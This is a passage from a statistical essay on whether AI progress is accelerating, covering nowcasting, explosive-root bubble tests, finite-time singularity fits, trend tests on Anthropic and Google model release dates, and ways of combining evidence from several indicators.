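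Mixed frequencies are the easiest problem to solve. The hidden rate can change monthly even if some indicators are quarterly. The equation for a quarterly average uses the mean of three monthly levels. A benchmark score is entered in the month the model was released. In a month with no data, the filter carries its prediction forward and the uncertainty grows.

Economists can check a nowcast against the official growth figure a few weeks later and compare methods over many quarters. AI progress has no equivalent figure, so the best available check is whether a statistical model predicts later benchmark scores.

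### Indices that leave out time

The ECI can also be estimated when some results are missing, but the method Ho and colleagues published has no equation linking a model's capability to that of earlier models.

The original ECI is better suited to break tests because a dynamic factor model, like partial pooling, pulls new scores towards the old trend. However, the factor model gives less weight to a new AI model with few results and directly estimates the uncertainty of the rate. Analysts can combine the two by fitting the index first and then passing its scores and standard errors to a Kalman filter. The filter assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, but they are not, because the scores share estimates of benchmark difficulty.

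No published AI capability index is known to use a full dynamic factor model. Moss's model comes closer than METR's two-step method, but its trend has a fixed shape and its data come from one kind of test.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR now publishes its own capability index, the MCI. It appears alongside time horizons in the 20 November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues on public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development. The update's title describes these abilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Rapid improvement does not necessarily mean that progress is accelerating. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which is steady progress on a logarithmic scale.

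The update also tested judgement. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed. Such tasks are hard to add to an index because no program can check the answers, and human graders' standards may drift between rounds of testing. In a factor model, this drift would look like a change in that indicator's rate of progress.

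Recent models are also harder to measure. Estimating a time horizon requires both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so METR could hardly tell how long its horizon was. METR also finds that as models approach the limit of what a suite can measure, the results depend more on the analyst's choices.

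The times humans take to complete tasks are another source of error. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. The same percentage increase for every model would leave the rate unchanged.

Productivity data could be another useful indicator, but they have also become harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many software developers now use AI agents to work on several tasks at once, which complicates measures based on the time each task takes.

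### Whether one factor is enough

A common rate describes AI progress well only if different skills speed up and slow down together. Zhu's study offers some evidence on whether benchmarks measure one ability or several. It uses a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot of 12 benchmarks, four of which serve as proxies for paid professional work or tasks that require tools.

Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between scores. Under the main rule, Zhu kept a factor only if it was stronger than 95% of those found in random data of the same size, and one factor passed. In a related calculation, a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

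Part of this agreement arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose two skills each improve by 14 points a year, and the models tested were released evenly over two years. Even if the skills have nothing else in common and each score has an independent error of 3 points, the correlation between them is 0.88. In Zhu's data, release dates accounted for half of the variation in the main factor. In a fit with three factors, removing the trend with release date lowered the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%.

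In a second test, Zhu checked whether extra factors help predict scores by hiding each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicting it from the other eleven. With linear methods, which predicted best, three factors did better than one. They lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Three factors also did better on the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to work-related tasks.

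The improvement is small, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees. The interval is probably too narrow, since one model can appear in the data at several effort settings. Earlier studies also disagree on the number of factors. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three among 29 language models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60. He notes that the count depends on the rule for keeping factors as much as on the data.

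These results show how models differ from one another, but not whether their rate of improvement changed. Two skills can be strongly correlated across models and still accelerate at different times. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures, which suggests that a single rate doesn't fully describe progress, although the data for the fourth covered only a short period.

When progress speeds up on some benchmarks but not others, the estimate from a model with one common rate depends on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose eight of 12 equally weighted benchmarks test coding and mathematics, where progress speeds up from 7 to 14 points a year, and the other four stay at 7. The estimated common rate rises to 11.7 points a year, which matches neither group. With four benchmarks in the first group and eight in the second, it would be 9.3.

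The problem would be visible in the residuals. In the first case, coding and mathematics scores would rise above the common trend by 2.3 points a year, while the others would fall below it by 4.7. An analyst could then estimate a separate rate for each group, but the estimates would be less precise. If the 12 benchmarks split evenly and their errors are independent, each rate uses half the data and its standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

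## Explosive-root and finite-time-singularity tests

The latent-rate models let the pace of progress drift up or down by chance. In explosive growth, the pace rises because the level has risen, as would happen if better AI models sped up the building of their successors. Economists developed formal tests for this pattern to find bubbles in share prices. Other researchers, many of them physicists, have tried to estimate when such growth would reach infinity.

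### Unit roots and explosive roots

The economists' tests start from an equation that links each value of a series to the one before:

yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is a random error and ρ is the root. If a shock moves y by 1 unit, its effect n periods later is ρⁿ. With ρ = 0.9, only 0.35 of the unit remains after ten periods. With ρ = 1, a unit root, the series is a random walk and the whole unit remains. With ρ = 1.1, an explosive root, the effect has grown to 2.6 units.

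To test for an explosive root, economists rewrite the equation in terms of changes:

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + ψ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

Here β is ρ − 1, α allows for a steady drift, and the lagged changes absorb short-term correlation. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error. Economists usually want to know whether shocks fade, so they look for large negative values. A bubble test is right-tailed, so only a large positive value counts as evidence against a unit root.

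### The bubble tests

A bubble may fill only part of a record, and a regression on all the data would weaken the evidence for it. Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, therefore calculated the ADF statistic over expanding windows. The first window covers the opening stretch of the record, each later window adds one observation, and the test uses the largest statistic. They dated the start of explosive growth in the Nasdaq share index to mid-1995, more than a year before US Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan spoke of "irrational exuberance".

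All these windows start at the first observation, so an early crash stays in every later window. *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ* (2022) explains that a series with several booms and crashes can look as if it keeps returning to an average, which hides the later bubbles. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, solved this by varying the window's start as well as its end. Their statistic, the GSADF, is the largest ADF statistic over all windows above a minimum length.

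The working-paper version, *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (2013), compares the two methods on the price-dividend ratio of the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010. The moving-window method detected the great crash, the postwar boom of 1954, Black Monday in 1987, the dot-com bubble and the subprime crisis. The expanding-window method detected only two episodes and missed the subprime crisis.

Using the largest statistic requires a higher critical value, as in a search over break dates. Analysts find this value by simulation. They generate thousands of random walks as long as the record, calculate the largest statistic for each, and take the value that only 5% of these statistics exceed. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019), a study of carbon permits, used 2,000 simulated series and then checked the result with 4,999 bootstrap samples.

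To estimate when a bubble started and ended, analysts fix the end of the window at each observation in turn and take the largest statistic over all possible starting points. *Testing for rational speculative bubbles in the Brazilian residential real-estate market* (2014) gives the formula for this backward-looking statistic. The estimated start is when the statistic first exceeds its critical value, and the estimated end is when it falls back below. The estimated start usually comes late, as a CUSUM alarm does.

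### Obstacles in AI data

Ordinary exponential growth has an explosive root. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2^(3/4) each quarter, so ρ is 1.68. Taking logarithms turns this growth into a constant increase per quarter, and ρ becomes 1. An explosive root in the logarithm would mean that growth is faster than exponential, but it would not imply divergence at a finite date, because a logarithm that grows exponentially is still finite at every date. Taking logarithms is unnecessary for the ECI, because steady progress on it is already a straight line.

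Short records are a harder problem. According to Skrobotov (2022), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, the recommended minimum window, as a share of a record with T observations, is

0.01 + 1.8/√T

This comes to 19 observations out of 100, or 8 out of 20. The theory behind the test holds in the limit of long series, and a regression on eight observations is far from that limit. Simulated critical values can account for the small sample, but only if the simulated series have the right drift and kind of noise.

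Drift strongly affects the threshold. In a single long window chosen in advance, the 5% threshold is about −0.1 for a series without drift and about 1.6 for one dominated by drift. Skrobotov reports a recommendation to compare the statistic with critical values for both cases. AI progress has a strong upward drift, so the higher thresholds apply, and critical values made for share prices would give too many false alarms.

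Skrobotov notes that a break in the drift can also produce a false alarm, and the ECI probably has such a break. I computed ADF statistics without lagged changes for the 17 quarterly readings from the break tests. They are negative in all ten expanding windows with at least seven quarterly changes. When the start of the window can also move, the largest of the 55 statistics is 2.4, for March 2023 to December 2024.

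That window shows a change of slope rather than explosive growth. The record rose by 0.8 points over the first four quarters and then by 5.7, 4.1 and 5.9 points in the next three, so the pace jumped and then stayed roughly constant. The statistic is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with only seven changes and a strong drift, a single window chosen in advance would need a value of about 2.0 to be significant, and the best of 55 windows would need a higher one.

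The test is also slow to detect real hyperbolic growth. With lasting shocks of half a doubling per quarter, the earlier example of a hyperbola that diverges after four years has an expected ADF statistic of about 1.2 after two years, which is below the threshold even for a single window. The expected statistic rises to about 3.9 after three years, but by then the departure from exponential growth would be obvious without a test.

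### Fitting a date of divergence

The alternative is to assume that growth feeds on itself and estimate when it would diverge. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, start from

dp/dt = rp^(1+δ)

where p is the size of the population or economy. If δ = 0, growth is exponential. For any δ above zero, the solution is

p = [δr(t_c − t)]^(−1/δ)

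which reaches infinity at the critical time t_c. Even a very small δ gives a finite date, so the date depends on a parameter that the early data barely determine.

Didier Sornette and co-workers extended this curve to financial bubbles by adding oscillations that speed up as the critical time approaches. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) gives their log-periodic power law as

ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ)

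where P is the price. The model has seven parameters. A is the log price expected at the critical time t_c, B and C set the size of the acceleration and of the oscillations, and α sets how sharply the curve steepens. The frequency ω determines how quickly the cycles shorten, and φ shifts them in time. Each cycle is shorter than the one before by a factor of e^(2π/ω), or about 2.7 when ω is 6.3.

In finance, α usually lies between 0 and 1, so the price stays finite at t_c and only its growth rate diverges. Sornette's group interprets t_c as the most likely time for the bubble to end, whether in a crash or a gradual change of regime.

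### The record on financial bubbles

Johansen and Sornette list successful fits to the crashes of 1929 and 1987, the Nasdaq crash of April 2000 and several others, along with 21 bubbles in South American and Asian markets. They made most of these fits after the event. A false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from a list of crashes that the curve fits, because that requires knowing how often the curve also fits rising markets that never crashed.

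Forecasts made in advance are better evidence. *The Chinese Equity Bubble* (2009) used data up to 9 July 2009 to predict that the Shanghai index would reach a critical level around 17–27 July. The index peaked on 4 August and lost about a fifth of its value in two weeks. The forecast was slightly early but got the direction right, though one forecast cannot establish a success rate.

The main criticism, made in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010), is that researchers tend to judge a fit by whether its exponent and frequency fall within accepted ranges taken from earlier crashes, rather than by a goodness-of-fit test. That paper gives the accepted range for the exponent as 0.15 to 0.51, whereas Johansen and Sornette allowed 0.2 to 0.7. When they fitted an extended version of the curve to two centuries of the Dow Jones index, they discarded most of the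 solutions for having implausible parameters and kept five.

They needed such rules because very different parameter values fit almost equally well. *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2011) made the best fit easier to find by rewriting the equation so that only three parameters, not four, require a nonlinear search, but this adds no information about t_c. Johansen and Sornette warned that their extended curve was "quite impossible" to fit to noisy data with a few hundred points or fewer, and the ECI frontier series used in the break tests has 17 points.

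### World population

The best-known date of divergence has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, crowding slows growth. They argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. Their fitted curve was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a standard deviation of 5.5 years on the date. The exponent is so close to 1 that the doubling time is about half the time remaining. The decimal date corresponds to 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday, and according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the exact day was a joke.

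The table compares the curve with actual population figures. The 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), and the others come from Johansen and Sornette.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

Gibbs reports that the formula held up until about 1993. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) likewise finds that it worked until the 1990s. But population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970. The curve's growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which passes 2.1% in late 1979. From 1980 the formula therefore required faster growth than the world had ever recorded, while actual growth was slowing. Checking growth rates would have revealed the failure about a decade earlier than checking total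 population did.

Johansen and Sornette refitted the data up to 1998 and got later dates. A plain power law gave 2078. Adding log-periodic oscillations gave two solutions, 2056 and 2079, and the 2056 solution fitted better. They then refitted the curve to eight versions of the data with points added or removed, set aside the version that ended in 1970, and settled on 2052 ± 10. The plain power law's date is well outside that range. The quoted error measures sensitivity to a few data points and does not cover the choice of curve.

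Yakovenko shows why the date is so uncertain. When Johansen and Sornette fixed the critical year at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, so a larger exponent can offset a later date. Yakovenko plots 1/N against time, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the date of divergence. The line through the data from 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in 2030, but the data after 2000 bend away from it.

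Johansen and Sornette argue that slower growth need not contradict the theory, because real systems round off a mathematical singularity as they approach it. Yakovenko makes a similar argument and predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. This rounding-off is physically reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute if both acceleration and deceleration count as evidence for it. Yakovenko's version is at least testable, because the predicted peak is only 2% above the 2023 population, and a population growing at nearly 1% a year would exceed it by about 2026.

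### World output

Johansen and Sornette found a similar critical date, 2053, for the Dow Jones index. Their curve implied that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and did not reach 40,000 until May 2024.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) models growth as a random process in which output grows faster on average as it gets larger, but is subject to lasting shocks. The fit to gross world product since 10,000 BC gave a median divergence date of 2047. Because shocks accumulate, the model produces a probability distribution for the date, and a slow decade delays the divergence without ruling it out. Apart from the pandemic slump and rebound, the world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year since 2020. A path that diverges in 2047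 requires the growth rate to keep rising, so these years are evidence against the median path.

The economist William Nordhaus tested for the causes of a singularity instead of extrapolating a curve. In the model of Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, growth accelerates if firms can easily replace labour with computers and other capital. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily. In the simplest model of this kind,

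capital income / labour income ∝ (effective capital / labour)^((σ−1)/σ)

If σ is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100% as effective capital grows. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* quotes a simulation with σ = 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more effective each year. The exponent is then 0.2, so technology alone raises the ratio of capital income to labour income by 1.9% a year. Capital's share would rise from one-third of income to half in 36 years, or sooner if firms also invest more. This shift would be visible long before growth became explosive.

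Nordhaus derived six such predictions, and Overcoming Bias reports that the data contradicted four of them. One of the four was that productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of Nordhaus's paper, reports that the paper concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

The tests used data from before large language models were in wide use. US labour productivity has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s, which weakens the productivity result. However, a few better years are not the sustained acceleration that the model predicts. An advantage of testing for causes is that each prediction can fail separately, whereas a fitted curve has little to check except its extrapolation.

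### What an AI series would need

Economists writing about AI have so far discussed explosive-root tests mainly for share prices. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) proposes applying them to AI stocks and valuation ratios, but cautions that explosive prices can reflect explosive fundamentals in a young technology. METR and Epoch AI have fitted hyperbolas to capability data, and Moss fitted a curve that diverges at a finite date, but none of these analyses used a right-tailed unit-root test or a log-periodic power law.

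A useful test would need about 100 regularly spaced observations, all scored in the same way, on a scale where steady progress is a straight line. A monthly capability index would take more than eight years to produce that many. Filling in the days between releases does not help, because many test windows would contain no new record. Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models span about 1,440 days, for which the formula gives a minimum window of 83 days, and nearly a year passed between GPT-4 and the next record.

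AI companies could produce a suitable series faster from their own experiments. If a company trained a small model every week with its latest methods and recorded how much computation the training needed to reach a fixed score, it would have 100 observations in less than two years. An explosive root in the logarithm of training efficiency, the inverse of that computation, would suggest that progress in training methods was speeding up further progress, provided the pace had not just increased once.

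## Testing whether models are being released faster

A long series of comparable scores would take years to collect, but release dates are already available and don't require a capability scale. Researchers can use them to test whether companies are launching models more often, which is a narrower question than whether the models are improving faster.

Statisticians treat model releases as a point process, a random sequence of events in time. Its rate is the expected number of events per unit of time. In the simplest case, the Poisson process, the rate is a constant λ and events happen independently. The number of events in s months then has a mean and variance of λs. If a company averages ten releases a year, the yearly count has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so seven releases one year and thirteen the next would not be surprising.

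Yearly counts of model releases are small, which makes them a poor guide to acceleration. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked a suggestion by the business professor Ethan Mollick that companies whose AI helps to build its successors should launch models ever faster. It found that Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled, to six flagship releases a year, and OpenAI's had more than doubled, to five. But increases this large can occur by chance even when the underlying rate is constant. If eight releases are each equally likely to fall in either of two years, there is a 14% chance that at least six will fall in the second.

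Real launches can also depart from the Poisson pattern. The variance of the counts exceeds their mean (overdispersion) if launches cluster, and is below the mean if a company launches on a regular schedule.

### The Laplace test

The Laplace test uses the dates themselves instead of yearly counts. If n events in a period of length T come from a Poisson process with a constant rate, their dates behave like n independent draws spread evenly over the period. Each date then has a mean of T/2 and a variance of T²/12, which gives the statistic

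U = (mean date − T/2) / (T√(1/(12n)))

Without a trend, U approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A rising rate puts more events late in the period and makes U positive, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the no-trend hypothesis when U is above 1.645. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, warns that the test works badly if the rate falls and then rises, because the early and late events balance out.

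Suppose companies release 20 models in 24 months and the rate doubles halfway through. A third of the releases then fall in the first year, with an average date of 6 months, and two-thirds fall in the second, with an average of 18. The expected mean date is 14 months, and the expected U is

(14 − 12) / (24√(1/240)) = 1.3

This is below the threshold, and the test detects the doubling only 36% of the time. An even chance of detecting it requires about 33 releases, and an 80% chance requires about 72. An even chance requires about 90 releases if the rate rises by half instead of doubling, and about 95 if it doubles only three months before the end of the period.

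### The power-law process

Reliability engineers, who study how often machines break down, also use a process whose rate changes as a power of time:

λ(t) = (β/θ)(t/θ)^(β−1)

The expected number of events by time t is (t/θ)^β. The constant θ sets the time scale, and β sets the trend. The rate is constant if β = 1, rises if β is larger and falls if it is smaller. For a machine under repair, engineers hope for a β below 1. The US standards agency NIST lists the process among the basic repair models in NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*. For events at times tᵢ, the estimate is

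β̂ = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

The Military Handbook test uses the statistic 2Σ ln(T/tᵢ), which follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom if the rate is constant. An unusually small value indicates a rising rate. According to the documentation for the R function *trend_test*, this test is best for a power-law trend, while the Laplace test is best for a rate that grows exponentially.

### Anthropic's and Google's release dates

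In any such test, the analyst must decide which models to count before calculating U. This test counts each new version number once, on its main release date, and excludes models without a version number, such as Claude Mythos Preview. The observation period for each developer starts with the release of its first model, which is also excluded from the count, and ends on 30 November 2026.

| Year | Claude versions | Gemini versions |
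|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 (11 Jul), 2.1 (21 Nov) | none |
| 2024 | 3 (4 Mar), 3.5 (20 Jun) | 1.5 (15 Feb) |
| 2025 | 3.7 (24 Feb), 4 (22 May), 4.1 (5 Aug), 4.5 (29 Sep) | 2.0 (30 Jan), 2.5 (25 Mar), 3 (18 Nov) |
| 2026 | 4.6 (5 Feb), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (9 Jun), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.5 (by 28 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 3.1 (19 Feb), 3.5 (19 May), 3.6 (21 Jul), 3.7 (13 Aug), 3.8 (2 Sep), 4 (13 Oct) |

Anthropic's observation period starts on 14 March 2023 and lasts 1,357 days. Four of the 15 releases fall in the first half and 11 in the second. U is about 1.8, with a p-value of about 0.035, and any plausible date for version 5.5 gives nearly the same result. The power-law estimate of β is 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.5. The Military Handbook test falls just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.056. This test gives great weight to the earliest events, and Claude 2 alone contributes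 a quarter of the sum of logarithms.

The result also depends on how Anthropic numbers its models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold two lines of large models, Fable and Opus. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 are Fable models, and version 5.5 is an Opus model. Without version 5.5, U falls to 1.5 and the p-value rises to 0.07.

However, these p-values assume that releases follow a Poisson process, and Anthropic's are more regular. The gaps in a Poisson process have a standard deviation equal to their mean, but for Anthropic the ratio of standard deviation to mean is only about 0.65. In 1974, P. A. W. Lewis and D. W. Robinson proposed dividing U by this ratio. The corrected statistic is about 2.8, or 2.5 without version 5.5, both well above the threshold. The ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 15 gaps, but Anthropic has probably been releasing new version numbers faster.

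With so few releases, the result for Google can depend on which ones are counted. All ten give a U of 1.9 and a p-value of 0.03, which also suggests a speed-up, but versions 3.5 to 3.8 were all Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line. Counting only Google's top models, and dating each version from its Pro model where there is one, leaves six releases and a U of 0.3. SwiftAlerts, using a rule meant to exclude minor versions, also concluded that Google was not accelerating.

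### Launches that trigger other launches

Pooling releases from several companies gives the test more dates, but those dates are less independent. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out within four weeks in November and December 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026. Some of this clustering may be coincidence, but a company with a nearly finished model has a reason to respond quickly to a rival's launch.

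Alan Hawkes introduced a model for events that trigger further events in 1971. In a Hawkes process, the rate is

λ(t) = μ + Σ αωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over all earlier events. The base rate μ covers launches that nobody provoked. Each launch raises the rate, and the effect fades at speed ω. On average, a launch directly triggers α others, which can trigger more in turn. If α is below 1, these chains die out, and the long-run rate is a steady μ/(1 − α). The launches come in bursts without any lasting speed-up.

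Over a long period, the variance of the count is 1/(1 − α)² times its mean. The typical size of U grows by the square root of that factor, so a test that assumes a Poisson process gives too many false alarms:

| Launches directly triggered by each launch (α) | Variance divided by mean | Chance of a false alarm at the 5% threshold | Releases for an even chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
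| 0 | 1 | 5% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 12% | 66 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 21% | 130 |

The last column assumes that the analyst knows α and raises the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5%. In practice the analyst has to estimate α from the same few dates, and a burst near the end of the record could mean either a high α or a rising base rate. The Hawkes process also assumes that a rival's launch creates additional launches, but a company may respond only by bringing forward a launch it had already planned. The dates would then cluster without changing the yearly total.

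### A test against placebo months

Analysts can guard against wrong assumptions by running the same test on dates when nothing special happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) did this for 2022. It used monthly counts of US patent documents about AI and an index of American Google searches for 20 AI-related terms, not data on model releases.

For each month of 2022, the researchers took the 12 months before and the 12 months after, and compared one model fitted to the whole window with separate models for the two halves. They put the improvements in predicting patents and searches on a common scale, then added them to get a score. Four months contained milestones: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight months served as placebos.

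February, a placebo month, ranked first of 12 with a score of 0.36. DALL-E 2's month ranked second with 0.13, although Rafe and Das write that no milestone month reached the top three. ChatGPT's month ranked 11th. The average score was −2.1 for milestone months and −2.3 for placebo months, so the test did not distinguish the two groups. The estimated links between patents and searches, which are not part of the score, changed most around ChatGPT's launch.

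This result is good evidence against choosing a well-known launch and then reporting a break there, but much weaker evidence that nothing changed. With 12 candidates, the p-value would have been 1/12, or about 0.08, even if ChatGPT had ranked first. Every window also included November 2022, so the placebo months were not free of ChatGPT's influence. US patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so most of those published in the year after ChatGPT's launch reflect work done before it.

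### Why more launches need not mean faster progress

Even a real rise in the release rate says little about capability, because

pace of progress = releases per year × average gain per release

If companies release twice as many models and each one improves half as much, the pace stays the same. Epoch AI lists ECI scores for OpenAI's models that show how small the steps can be:

| Model | Release date | ECI |
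|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 |

GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5. After GPT-5.2, OpenAI released three more versions in 133 days, or about eight a year. They gained an average of 1.5 points each, or 12 points a year, slightly below the trend of 14 for reasoning models. Counting only launches would have made this period look exceptionally fast.

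Developers release some models to offer a lower price rather than a higher score. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as close to Claude Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. Gemini 3.5 Flash likewise scored 156.3 on the ECI, just below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6.

One generation can also produce several launches. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026, and then Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day, with the same capabilities but different access rules. Counting model names gives five releases for these two generations.

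Developers choose release dates partly for business or safety reasons. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for extra testing of its hacking abilities and then gave it to selected organisations before other customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Google gave Gemini 4 to selected organisations on 30 September 2026, two weeks before its general release. If developers add or drop such stages, the time between releases changes even if the pace of development does not.

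Counting only large improvements avoids most of these problems. The investor Tunguz found that the major companies' release rate had been flat since November 2025, with a median of about 3.5 months between gains of at least three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The record is short and contains few gains that large, so a trend test would have little power.

### Joining record scores with straight lines

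More frequent releases can also distort a capability trend. Suppose the best achievable score rises by 14 points a year and companies release a model every six months. If the analyst carries each record forward until the next one, the chart is up to date on release day but 7 points behind just before the next release, and 3.5 points behind on average. If companies switch to a release every two months, the average shortfall drops to 1.2 points. The chart gains 2.3 points, or two months of progress, although the underlying pace has not changed.

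Drawing a straight line from each record to the next removes this effect. If every record lies on the same steady trend of 14 points a year, the joined line has that slope whether releases come two months or six months apart. Epoch AI therefore uses interpolated daily scores in one version of the data. It also measured some prediction errors day by day, so that months with many releases would not count more than months with few.

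Interpolation delays live monitoring, because the analyst cannot draw the line between two records until the later model comes out. The interpolated daily values also add no independent evidence, and treating them as separate observations would make any change of pace look far more certain than it is. Interpolation does not remove the upward bias of record scores either.

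## Combining evidence from many indicators

An analyst who tests release dates, benchmark scores and time horizons together has more evidence than one series can offer, but also more chances of a false alarm. Suppose ten independent indicators show no real change and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance that at least one test signals an acceleration is then

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

This is separate from the problem of repeating one test over time, and an analyst who monitors ten indicators after every release has both.

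### Correcting for several tests

The table lists ten invented p-values from smallest to largest, with the limits that two standard corrections set for them.

| Indicator | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| F | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
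| G | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| H | 0.31 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| I | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| J | 0.82 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, A to E are all significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, after which only A is significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the indicators are related. The correction also lowers power, so an indicator with an 80% chance of detecting a real acceleration at the 5% level has a 46% chance at the stricter level.

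Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict procedure in 1995. The limit is 5%/10 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 5%/10 for the next, and so on. The analyst finds the largest p-value within its limit, then counts its indicator and every indicator with a smaller p-value as signals. Here that p-value is D's, so A to D all count, even though C's exceeds its own limit.

The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported signals that are false. Keeping this rate at 5% is a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni's, but it suits an analyst who wants to know which indicators have sped up and can tolerate an occasional mistake. The guarantee holds for independent indicators and for common forms of positive dependence. To cover every form of dependence, the analyst has to divide the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, and then none of the ten indicators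 passes.

### Pooling weak signals

Both corrections look for indicators that are convincing individually. Pooling tests whether the results are too strong as a group to be chance. R. A. Fisher's method, from 1932, adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If nothing has changed and the n indicators are independent, X follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Samuel Stouffer's method, from 1949, first converts each p-value into a standard normal score zᵢ, so that 0.05 becomes 1.64 and 0.5 becomes 0, and then calculates

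Z = Σ zᵢ/√n

For the ten invented values, X is 57.9 and Z is 4.2. Both correspond to a p-value of about 0.00001. Stouffer's method is more sensitive to many weak signals, and Fisher's to a few strong ones. If all ten p-values were 0.10, none would be significant alone, but Stouffer's method would give a combined p-value of 0.00003 and Fisher's 0.0008.

These figures assume the scores are independent. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the sum of the zᵢ has variance n + n(n − 1)ρ instead of n. With ten indicators and ρ = 0.7, the variance is 73. Dividing the sum by √73 instead of √10 lowers Z from 4.2 to 1.5 and raises the p-value to 0.06. A nominal 5% test that ignored this correlation would give a false alarm 27% of the time.

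The same formula gives the effective number of indicators, meaning how many independent ones would have an equally precise average:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.7) = 1.4

Adding more indicators hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even a hundred indicators with the same correlation provide only as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

### How correlated AI benchmarks are

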